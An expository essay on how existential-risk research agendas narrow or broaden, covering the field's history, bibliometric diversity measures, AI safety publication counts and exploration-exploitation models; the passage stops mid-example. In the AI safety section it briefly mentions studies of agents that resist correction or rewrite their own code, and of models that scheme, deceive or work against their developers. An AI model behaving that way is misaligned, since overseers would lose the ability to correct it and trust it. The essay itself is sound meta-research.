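# How research agendas on existential risk narrow or broaden, and what keeps questions open

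## Existential risk research and what an agenda is

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. It covers hazards such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers cannot control. Its researchers come from philosophy, computer science, the natural sciences, law and public policy. The field is young and fairly small, so a great deal depends on which questions they choose. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that one of the earliest discussions at the Oxford institute was about how to choose research priorities, because there were endless important questions and limited time and money.

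One worry about these choices is that researchers pursue technical fixes too early, before anyone has worked out what the problem is. Whether this worry is fair depends partly on what counts as an agenda and as early.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope ranges from personal through local to global. In intensity, a harm is endurable if people can recover from it or at least find ways to live with it, and terminal if they cannot recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal because its outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's view, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten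 years would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not recovery is possible. Nobody has settled how large the share must be. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute excluded a disaster with 10,000 deaths, included one with 10 million, and left the range between them undecided. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, quotes another definition that requires the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage. A tenth of humanity in 2008 was well over 600 million people, so an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million could count as a global catastrophe by the first standard and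 fall far short of the second.

The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. A permanent halt in technological progress would be existential by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died. Most scholars now prefer the broader category, according to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*. The chapter argues that Bostrom's threshold is callous and too high to be useful.

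### What it means for an agenda to narrow

A research agenda is the set of questions a community treats as worth working on, together with the methods it accepts for answering them. An agenda narrows when the variety of the work falls and broadens when it rises. Variety can refer to at least four things, so a claim that an agenda has narrowed or broadened is unclear unless it specifies which one.

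- Which hazards people study. A field that drops supervolcanoes and takes up nothing new has narrowed here.
- Which kinds of remedy they work on. Beard and Torres describe a scheme by three scholars of disaster law, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, that separates hazard, vulnerability and exposure. If a huge volcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, the vulnerability is a food supply that can fail worldwide, and the exposure is the dimmed sunlight that connects them. Researchers can work on any of these, on institutions, or on recovery afterwards. Direct technical mitigation is the part of the work that tries to make the hazard itself safer by technical means.
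- Which methods they accept. Climate models, surveys of expert opinion, histories of collapsed societies and abstract arguments about probability may all bear on the same hazard.
- Which assumptions they make about values and the future. Some researchers think extinction would be bad chiefly because of the people who would die, others because of all the people who would then never live. Some take it for granted that any dangerous technology will arrive sooner or later.

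A field can broaden at one of these levels while narrowing at another, as Bostrom's 2002 paper shows. Earlier authors had mostly written about one danger at a time. Bostrom greatly broadened the range of hazards by putting self-replicating nanomachines, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered viruses, physics experiments, asteroids and runaway warming on a single list, along with the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down. But the paper narrowed the assumptions about value. One of its four classes of existential disaster is sudden extinction, and Bostrom defined the other three by what becomes of "posthumanity", the radically enhanced successors that transhumanists hope humans will turn into. Much of the scheme is therefore of little use to readers who don't share that hope.

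Beard and Torres also criticize the paper for focusing on technologies and neglecting who might use them. This seems a little overstated, since Bostrom does mention tyrants, terrorists and lone psychopaths, though mostly as people who might get hold of a technology. Torres also coined the term "agential risk" for the neglected subject, and so has a stake in the claim that it was neglected.

### From nuclear fears to a field

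Writers imagined human extinction long before scientists studied it. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague and other disasters kill everyone but one man. Beard and Torres trace the start of the scientific work to nuclear weapons. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. That warning led in 1957 to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss disarmament. Environmental warnings appeared in the same period, from Rachel Carson's on pesticides in 1962 to the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

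These scientists generally traced a simple chain from one cause to one catastrophe. They could also be narrow about remedies. Beard and Torres report that many opposed famine relief, civil defence and other measures to limit the harm, because they doubted these would work and saw a trade-off between protecting people from a hazard and stopping it at the source.

Beard and Torres date the field proper to Bostrom's paper, which called for more research because scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. Three years later Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute with initial funding for three years. Its first major project was about the ethics of human enhancement, and it had three salaried researchers besides the director. In 2008 Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which had 25 expert contributors by the Oxford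 Martin School's count, and the institute held a conference on the same theme. The organisers had practical reasons for treating such different dangers as one subject. For instance, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere, and anyone with limited money has to compare risks before spending it.

Other institutes followed over the next decade. The dates below come from Beard and Torres and from Sandberg.

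| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears; the Oxford conference takes place in July |
| 2011 | Seth Baum founds the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk starts in Cambridge |
| 2014 | The Future of Life Institute starts; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
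| 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence start |
| 2017 | Allan Dafoe sets up the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2018 | Hilary Greaves sets up the Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
| 2020 | Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*; Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute |
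| 2021 | The governance programme leaves the university and becomes the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |

### Effective altruist money and the turn to AI

Much of the field's growth after 2012 came with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. Its members compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, a test that the foundation Open Philanthropy first developed. They began with global poverty, but many then moved to the long-term future, arguing that most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet. Beard and Torres think the movement's largest contribution to the field was probably money and staff. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak the institute had around 40 staff.

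AI was already becoming more central to the institute's work. Sandberg recalls that members had discussed its dangers for years without making them a core part of their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began a general book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. People who built AI systems doubted there was any real science in the subject, so the institute's researchers started to publish at AI conferences. This helped AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, gain standing among engineers.

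Beard and Torres add that many members of the effective altruism movement put AI first without necessarily thinking it the most likely cause of a catastrophe. These members judged that their own money and effort would go furthest there, because AI safety was neglected and tractable, while nuclear security and climate change already had plenty of people working on them. The movement also produced a much longer list of possible remedies. Nick Beckstead, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future, wanted researchers to consider "broad" strategies such as better education, science and political systems. But the movement's method for choosing priorities still drew many people to AI and to engineered or natural pandemics.

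The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. Its lead researchers had left over time after the freeze of 2020, and in late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom, in a statement reprinted in The Oxford Times, spoke of a pressure to conform in a philosophy faculty when most of the institute's researchers were no longer philosophers. Both explanations come from the institute's side of the dispute. In its farewell statement, the institute pointed to AI companies, government agencies and specialised centres that now work on its old subjects. It is less clear who has taken over its search for subjects that nobody works on yet.

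### Three waves, told from the third

Beard and Torres sort the work since 2002 into three waves, a useful scheme because the waves differ in their aims, methods and definitions. Researchers in the first wave wanted a vast and technologically enhanced future, classified risks by their main cause, and relied a good deal on abstract reasoning about humanity's place in time. Those in the second wave, that of effective altruism, dropped the commitment to transhumanism but still aimed to maximise value, using probability estimates and expected-value calculations. The definition of existential risk also changed when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015 to call an event existential if it destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value.

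Third-wave researchers study how hazards interact with fragile societies, and they do not share a single ethical theory. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies threats by which critical systems they would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to stop it. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow, messy ones such as soil loss and freshwater scarcity.

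Beard and Torres place themselves in this third wave. They are fair in some respects, crediting both effective altruism and the systems approach with valuable insights and warning that the waves are not schools and that many scholars have moved between them. But they call effective altruism's notion of importance "simplistic" and the alternative "more nuanced", and they count Torres's own papers among the advances. They also predict that most people would find the goals of the first wave absurd, but cite no survey. Their account ends in 2020, and it mentions only in passing that third-wave researchers, while taking up new questions, pay less attention to what a flourishing future would look like.

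*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives some outside support for the general direction. It grouped publications by the references they share and found that the literature began with a narrow set of philosophical discussions and slowly expanded to subjects such as global food security. The study is not quite independent, because three of its nine authors work at the Cambridge centre where Avin and colleagues devised their scheme, although software did the initial grouping.

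### When a fix comes too early

Work on a hazard usually has three steps, though they rarely happen in a clean order. Someone notices the hazard, people state the problem (how the harm would come about, whom it would reach, and what would count as having dealt with it), and people work on mitigation. Sandberg describes a similar routine at the Oxford institute: spot an overlooked topic, show that it matters, invent the concepts needed to work on it, and hand it on once others take it seriously. Problem-finding is research into what the problem is and whether people have stated it correctly, and it can happen before mitigation or alongside it.

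Nuclear war shows why the middle step matters. Physicists first feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but quickly dismissed the idea. By 1955 they were worried about radioactive fallout. In the early 1980s atmospheric scientists proposed that firestorms could lift soot into the stratosphere, where it would block the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Having fewer warheads reduces the danger from both fallout and soot, but other remedies depend on the mechanism. A fallout shelter does little for people whose crops have failed, and a grain reserve does not stop radiation.

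A field moves too early when it commits most of its people and money to one kind of remedy while the statement of the problem is still likely to change in a way that would make that remedy much less useful. By this test, arms reduction was reasonable to pursue in 1955, but a programme of shelters alone would have been a poor bet in the same year, so the date of a commitment is not enough to show that it came too early.

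The AI case is harder to judge. The Oxford institute hired its technical researchers while Bostrom was still writing the book that set out the problem, and created a governance programme only in 2017. Sandberg writes that by then the staff could see that a technical solution might not be enough, because getting developers to build and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems. The institute seems to have restated the problem after it had begun trying to solve it. But two technical hires do not commit a field to one approach. Armstrong, one of the two, had also published a model of competition between AI developers with Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2013, so the technical researchers were identifying some of the problems themselves.

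Bostrom also argued in his 2002 paper that mitigation has to begin before any existential disaster has happened. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by suffering many of them and adjusting each time, but nobody gets a second attempt after an existential disaster. This also makes it more dangerous to state the problem badly, since there may be no survivable accident to reveal the mistake.

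## How narrow the field is, by several measures

To find out whether a field has narrowed, researchers usually sort its publications into topics and look at how the work divides among them. Several teams have done this for catastrophic risk, for AI research in general and for AI safety. Their answers differ, partly because they use different measures and define the field differently.

### Measuring variety

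The simplest measure is a share, the part of all papers or money that goes to one topic. A field has as many shares as it has topics, though, so it is useful to have one number for the whole distribution. A common choice is Shannon entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the topics, the entropy H is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. H is zero when one topic takes everything, and highest when all topics have equal shares. Entropy is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the effective number of topics, which is e^H, the exponential of the entropy. This is the number of equally large topics that would have the same entropy. Four equal topics give exactly 4.

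Suppose an invented field splits its budget 40/30/20/10 between four topics. Its entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28, which gives e^1.28, or about 3.6 effective topics. Ten years later the split is 70/10/10/10. The entropy is now 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.94, which gives about 2.6 effective topics. The effective number has fallen by about one, even though all four topics are still funded.

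Now suppose that the total budget grew from $10 million to $60 million over the same ten years.

| Topic | Share at first | Money at first | Share later | Money later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40% | $4 million | 70% | $42 million |
| Pandemics | 30% | $3 million | 10% | $6 million |
| Nuclear war | 20% | $2 million | 10% | $6 million |
| Volcanoes | 10% | $1 million | 10% | $6 million |
| Effective topics | 3.6 | | 2.6 | |

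Nuclear war research has halved as a share of the field, but its funding has tripled. Its researchers are much better off if they need salaries and computer time, but their smaller share may hurt them if they compete with AI researchers for graduates or ministers' attention.

Something similar happened at the large AI conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the keywords of 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew steadily, but large language models overtook it as the most common topic in 2024. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on neural machine translation has stayed about the same since 2022 while the conference has almost tripled in size, so the topic's share must have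 fallen by more than half.

An effective number reflects how many topics there are and how evenly the work divides among them, but not how different the topics are. A field split equally between two ways of testing chatbots scores 2, the same as a field split equally between chatbots and volcanoes. The Rao-Stirling index accounts for these differences by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, which researchers can estimate from how rarely the two occur in the same paper. It is a better measure in principle, but the result may depend on how researchers define distance.

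### The literature on catastrophic risk

The review by Jehn and colleagues is the first systematic map of the existential risk literature. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in each document's title, abstract or, where available, full text. They found 3,437 documents, but many were irrelevant because people also write about the existential risk to a patient or an industry.

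They sorted the documents by shared references, a method called bibliographic coupling. They gave rarer references more weight, because citing the same famous work is weak evidence that two papers share a subject. For example, if four documents in the set cite a study of harvests after volcanic eruptions, that shared reference adds 1/4 of a point to the similarity between any two of them. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, sharing that reference adds only 1/200 of a point.

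Software then grouped the most strongly linked documents. About half had no connection to the main group and dropped out, although the team checked them by hand for anything important. After reading titles and abstracts, the researchers also removed the groups that most of them judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundational texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, global resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

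The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundational texts and governance were prominent until 2010, after which the work spread more evenly across the clusters. The food security cluster began only in 2015. Jehn and colleagues mention that degrowth research, another young field, broadened in the same way.

AI accounts for about a quarter of the documents in a typical year, with climate change a close second, and nearly all the other clusters discuss AI at least in part. Jehn and colleagues call this dominance, but it seems fairly mild. If one of ten clusters has a quarter of the documents and the other nine share the rest equally, the field has about 9.1 effective topics. The real number must be lower, because climate change is also large and some clusters are small, but AI's share alone does little to reduce it.

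In 2020 the field published fewer documents, although scientific output as a whole did not fall. The pandemics cluster grew that year, while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put their usual subjects aside to work on COVID-19, in some cases outside academia. The field is so small that a few dozen people changing priorities can shift its mix of topics within months.

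The field's variety also depends on a few people. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have written the most documents, and small groups of authors produced most of the foundational texts and an even larger share of the work on food security. Many of the most prolific authors belong to four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), where Jehn also works, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre, and the Oxford institute, which has since closed. A topic can therefore look well established in a chart of clusters and still be at risk if one small organisation loses its funding. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman.

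Some large hazards hardly appear. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. This is odd, because Boyd and Wilson, in a study that Jehn and colleagues cite, found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library concerned nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues also found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse, and no document that explicitly examines conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. Asteroids are scarce too, but this worries them less because a large impact is very unlikely soon.

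### What a search for the field's own terms misses

These gaps come partly from the search. Scientists had studied nuclear war for decades before anyone coined the term "global catastrophic risk", and they still don't need it. Political scientists write about war between great powers in their own journals, and ecologists have long studied collapsing ecosystems. The climate cluster likewise contains more catastrophic risk researchers than climate scientists. Jehn's own study of seaweed as a food after nuclear war is missing from the main set because it never uses either search phrase.

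The missing cluster therefore means that people who use the field's vocabulary seldom write mainly about nuclear war, though many others do. This still matters because nuclear war and AI are harder to compare if the experts on each do not read the same literature.

The search also misses technical work on AI safety, because engineers can easily write a whole paper on making a model safer without mentioning existential risk. Much technical work also appears only on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite Kirchner and others, who tried in 2022 to gather AI research from many kinds of sources. Only a small fraction of the research they gathered had appeared in traditional academic outlets.

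In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) counted 160 papers on AI safety at ten conferences in 2023. By a rough calculation, adding them to the 150 or so documents in that year's catastrophic risk literature would raise AI's share from a quarter to almost two-thirds, if few papers are in both sets. But this calculation adds engineering papers on AI without adding papers on vaccines, arms control and crop storage. With those included, AI's share might well fall below a quarter. The original figure of a quarter is AI's share of a literature defined by its use of the same two terms, so it is a poor guide to how much work is done on each danger.

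The review's data also stop in July 2024, so 2023 is the last complete year. Silva counted 580 safety papers for 2024 and 1,282 for 2025, and funders have moved money towards AI. The catastrophic risk literature may have kept diversifying since 2023, but the review cannot show whether it has.

### AI research as a whole

Researchers worried about AI research narrowing before anyone had mapped the field of AI safety. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) feared that deep learning, which trains networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, would crowd out other approaches before its drawbacks were clear. They compared it to the combustion engine, which drove out steam and electric cars long before anyone measured the damage from its fumes.

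One study selected the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, in an archive that ran to August 2020. A topic model, software that finds words that tend to occur together, produced 557 usable topics. The study then measured variety in three ways. Measures of balance, including Shannon entropy, reflect how evenly the papers divide among topics. The Rao-Stirling index also accounts for the distance between topics. The third measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up distances regardless of how many papers each topic has, so a few unusual papers can keep it high.

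Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose and levelled off earlier. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other topic models and samples, they mostly found the same rise and plateau, and in some versions a decline at the end. The question mark in their title is therefore deserved. By their main measures, AI research was more varied in 2020 than in 2012, but it had stopped becoming more varied. (They also found that papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than the rest.)

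A later study puts the turn toward narrowing several years earlier. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and close to 1 when one topic has nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise, a rise they tentatively attribute to deep learning. They describe this as consistent with earlier findings of narrowing. That is roughly right for the late 2010s, but the two studies found opposite trends from 2012 to 2017.

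The difference may come from who posts preprints. Of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues studied, 94% date from after 2012. If researchers from one subfield after another began posting their work, the archive would have become more varied even if AI research had not. Klinger and colleagues tried drawing the same number of papers from each year, but this corrects only for the archive's size, not for changes in who posts to it. Zhou and colleagues used established conferences and journals, where this problem is smaller, so their earlier date is probably better.

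Neither study covers the arrival of chatbots. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of all papers at the five conferences they studied. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. They do not calculate an index of diversity, and their keyword counts would include a paper on compressing a language model in the same total as a paper on whether it understands grammar. AI researchers clearly concentrate more on language models than they did in 2020, but it is less clear that they ask fewer kinds of question about them.

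### AI safety research

How broad AI safety looks depends heavily on what counts as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a wide definition. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them.

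They sorted the papers by the type of risk that each addresses. The most common type was noise and outliers, for instance a classifier that fails on blurred pictures or learns from wrong labels. After that, in order, came:

- poor monitoring, including models whose workings nobody understands;
- systems designed for the wrong requirements;
- lack of control, including agents whose goals do not match human preferences;
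- unsafe exploration by agents that learn through trial and error;
- deliberate attacks;
- conditions that change after training;
- undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code.

The few papers that directly discussed existential risk belonged to the last and rarest type. Across all types, the papers mostly used practical methods. The largest group tested new algorithms, followed by papers that trained simulated agents and papers that offered benchmarks or other tools for analysis. About 10% offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them.

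Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field and that people are wrong to equate it with existential risk. Their evidence supports this only if AI safety is defined broadly. They searched for "robust", which brought in a lot of ordinary reliability engineering that would exist even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. They also acknowledge leaving out online forums and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction often publish. Both choices make existential risk look like a smaller part of the field.

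Silva defined safety much more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and put ordinary robustness research in a separate class. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and 2,182 counted as safety papers. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

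| Group of topics | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and monitoring | 779 | 35.7% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and robustness to attack | 549 | 25.2% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Safeguards, evaluations, and studies of specific threats | 259 | 11.9% |
| Oversight of systems that people cannot easily check, and safety with many agents | 132 | 6.0% |
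| Theory of agents and alignment | 37 | 1.7% |
| Governance, forecasting and the welfare of AI systems | 28 | 1.3% |

The formula for effective topics gives 4.8 for these seven groups. When Silva divided the same papers into 19 topics, the effective number was still only 6.9, because interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training together make up 72% of the papers. The number of categories can also change how safety compares with another field. Silva sorted 4,226 papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, into seven groups as well, and they come to 4.7 effective topics, almost the same as safety. With 20 categories, ethics has 10.5 effective topics and is clearly more varied than safety. A figure for a field's diversity should therefore be reported with the number of categories used to calculate it.

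Very few of the safety papers are directly about the dangers the field is best known for. Silva found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on keeping control of models that may be working against their developers, and 1 on biological risk. Together they make up 1.3% of the total. This probably understates the interest in catastrophe, since each paper could have only one main topic, and a paper that studies a model's internals to detect lying may well count under interpretability. Still, it suggests that the technical AI safety work presented at conferences consists mostly of general tools that aren't aimed at any particular catastrophe.

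The range of evidence is narrower still. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only 1.1% of the safety papers include studies of people (10.5% for ethics), 0.8% draw on systems in use (4.8% for ethics), and 0.4% audit a system (4.9% for ethics).

Silva aims to show that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and reports that none of the 2,182 papers names a Black community. That result follows partly from the definitions, which class most research on social bias as ethics, as Silva acknowledges. The figures on methods are less affected by this problem, because a paper on loss of control could include a study of people or of systems in use. The classification seems reasonably sound. A second language model agreed with 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage, but agreed less often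 on whether safety was central to it.

Companies' own safety research leans towards testing and alignment, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025).

A field can also be varied overall while its members encounter little of that variety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from twelve conferences. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, and that 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Measured by a count of topics, the two camps together would be more varied than either alone, yet a researcher in one may rarely work with anyone from the other.

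The split is less clean than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller assigned people to camps by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both camps. Their definition of safety was also broader than Silva's. It included robustness and explainability, which bring some safety research closer to the concerns of ethics.

### Hazards, remedies, methods and assumptions

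People who say the field has broadened usually mean that it covers more hazards. The evidence for this is moderately good, but only for literature that uses the field's own terms, and only up to 2023. However, only some of the ten clusters of Jehn and colleagues are hazards. AI and pandemics are, but governance and food security are kinds of remedy, and transhumanism is a view about what the future should hold. Food security, the clearest newcomer, would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, so its arrival broadened the range of remedies more than the list of hazards.

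The range of remedies is harder to judge for AI. Hardly any of the conference papers that Silva counted are about governance, but lawyers and political scientists do not usually publish at machine learning conferences. A fair comparison would need to cover technical work, policy research and the online forums together. The conference figures do show that technical safety research concentrates heavily on a few approaches.

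Methods give the strongest evidence of narrowness, at least in AI safety, where nearly all researchers measure models and hardly any study the people who use them. It is less clear whether the field has narrowed over time, because the 94% figure covers 2020 to 2025 as a whole and there are only 34 safety papers from 2020 to compare with later ones. The field may have been this narrow from the start.

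These studies are worst at covering assumptions about values and the future. Software can detect that two papers share references, but not whether their authors agree. Jehn and colleagues found that researchers in many disciplines still cite the foundational texts, probably for their definitions of existential risk, but a critic of Bostrom has to cite his definition just as a follower does. British and American authors dominate the field, and people from the same few universities may well share a view of which futures are worth protecting, but someone would have to ask them to find out.

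## When it pays to settle on a few approaches

A field may be right to work on only a few approaches. Researchers who are testing unfamiliar ideas aren't developing ones that already work, and a field that never stopped testing would never finish anything. This is a trade-off between exploration, which means trying options of unknown value, and exploitation, which means using the option that looks best so far. A field settles too early if another test would have been worth more than the work given up to run it.

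### A choice between two approaches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research team has a known approach that succeeds half the time, and someone suggests a new one. The new approach has a 30% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 80% of the time; otherwise it is poor and succeeds 20% of the time. One trial, which takes one period of work, reveals which it is. Statisticians call this kind of choice a two-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between two slot machines.

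During the trial, the team's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, which is 0.12 lower than the 0.50 it would have had with the known approach. Afterwards the team keeps the new approach if it is good and otherwise returns to the known one. Its chance of success in each later period is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is 0.09 higher than if it had never tried the new approach.

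| Periods in all | Expected successes with the known approach | Expected successes with a trial first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.69 | +0.69 |

The trial is worthwhile only if there are three or more periods in all. The new approach is probably worse, and a team that compared the averages, 0.50 and 0.38, would never try it. The trial can still be worthwhile because a bad result affects only one period, while a good result benefits the team in every later period.

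With a short deadline, it makes sense to stay with known approaches. Two researchers can agree about the merits of every approach to AI safety and still disagree about whether the field is too narrow, because one expects dangerous systems in three years and the other in thirty. The deadline also affects when to explore. A team with ten periods should run its trial near the start, since a trial in either of the last two periods would not gain enough to make up for what the team gave up to run it.

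However, people who expect a short deadline are usually unsure of it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the team has two periods and a 20% chance that it has ten. On average, it has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 periods left after the trial. These are worth 2.6 × 0.09 = 0.234, almost twice what the team gives up to run the trial. So exploration can be worthwhile even when the deadline is probably too short for it.

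Whether to settle on a few approaches also depends on which successes matter. The table counts success in every period equally, but researchers preparing for a dangerous technology may care mainly about having a working approach when it arrives. If only the last period counts, two periods are enough to justify trying a new approach, because a trial in the first raises the chance of success in the second from 0.50 to 0.59. But approaches usually improve with practice, and a team that spends a period on a new approach loses a period of practice on the old one.

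### Dividing the work

A field has many teams, so it can explore and exploit at the same time. Suppose ten teams share their results and have two periods left. If one team runs the trial, it loses 0.12 in the first period, and all ten gain 0.09 in the second, so the field as a whole gains 0.78. But the team that ran the trial is 0.03 worse off, while each of the others is 0.09 better off, so every team would prefer that another team explored.

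The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how rewards might solve this kind of problem. In their models, as *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes them, each scientist works out how much they would add to a project and what reward they could expect from it. Kitcher and Strevens showed that, under certain assumptions, scientists who care only about their own rewards can divide the work in the best way for the community.

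Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem. There is a 60% chance that method A will work, a 30% chance that method B will, and a 10% chance that neither will. If all ten use A, the community fails 40% of the time. Now suppose one person gets all the credit, and that person is equally likely to be anyone using the successful method. With all ten on A, each has a 6% chance of the credit, while the first to switch to B would have a 30% chance. People keep switching until seven work on A and three on B, when nobody can improve their chance by moving. If three people are enough to make B work, the community now succeeds 90% of the time.

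Scientists do reward discoveries in roughly this way, since the first person to make one usually gets the credit. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Strevens argued that this priority rule encourages a useful variety of methods.

The priority rule probably doesn't work as well for existential risk. Weisberg and Muldoon note that these models suit races with a definite end, such as the race to find the structure of DNA, and that the scientists in them already know how promising each project is. Nobody can tell when a researcher has prevented human extinction. Someone who works on a neglected remedy may be right and never get the credit, so the hope of credit gives them less reason to take that chance.

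### When it helps to know less

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients for bacteria and found none. His stain did not show the relevant bacterium well, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody behaved badly. The study was large and seemed careful, and it persuaded nearly everyone at once. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. Starting in 1979, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

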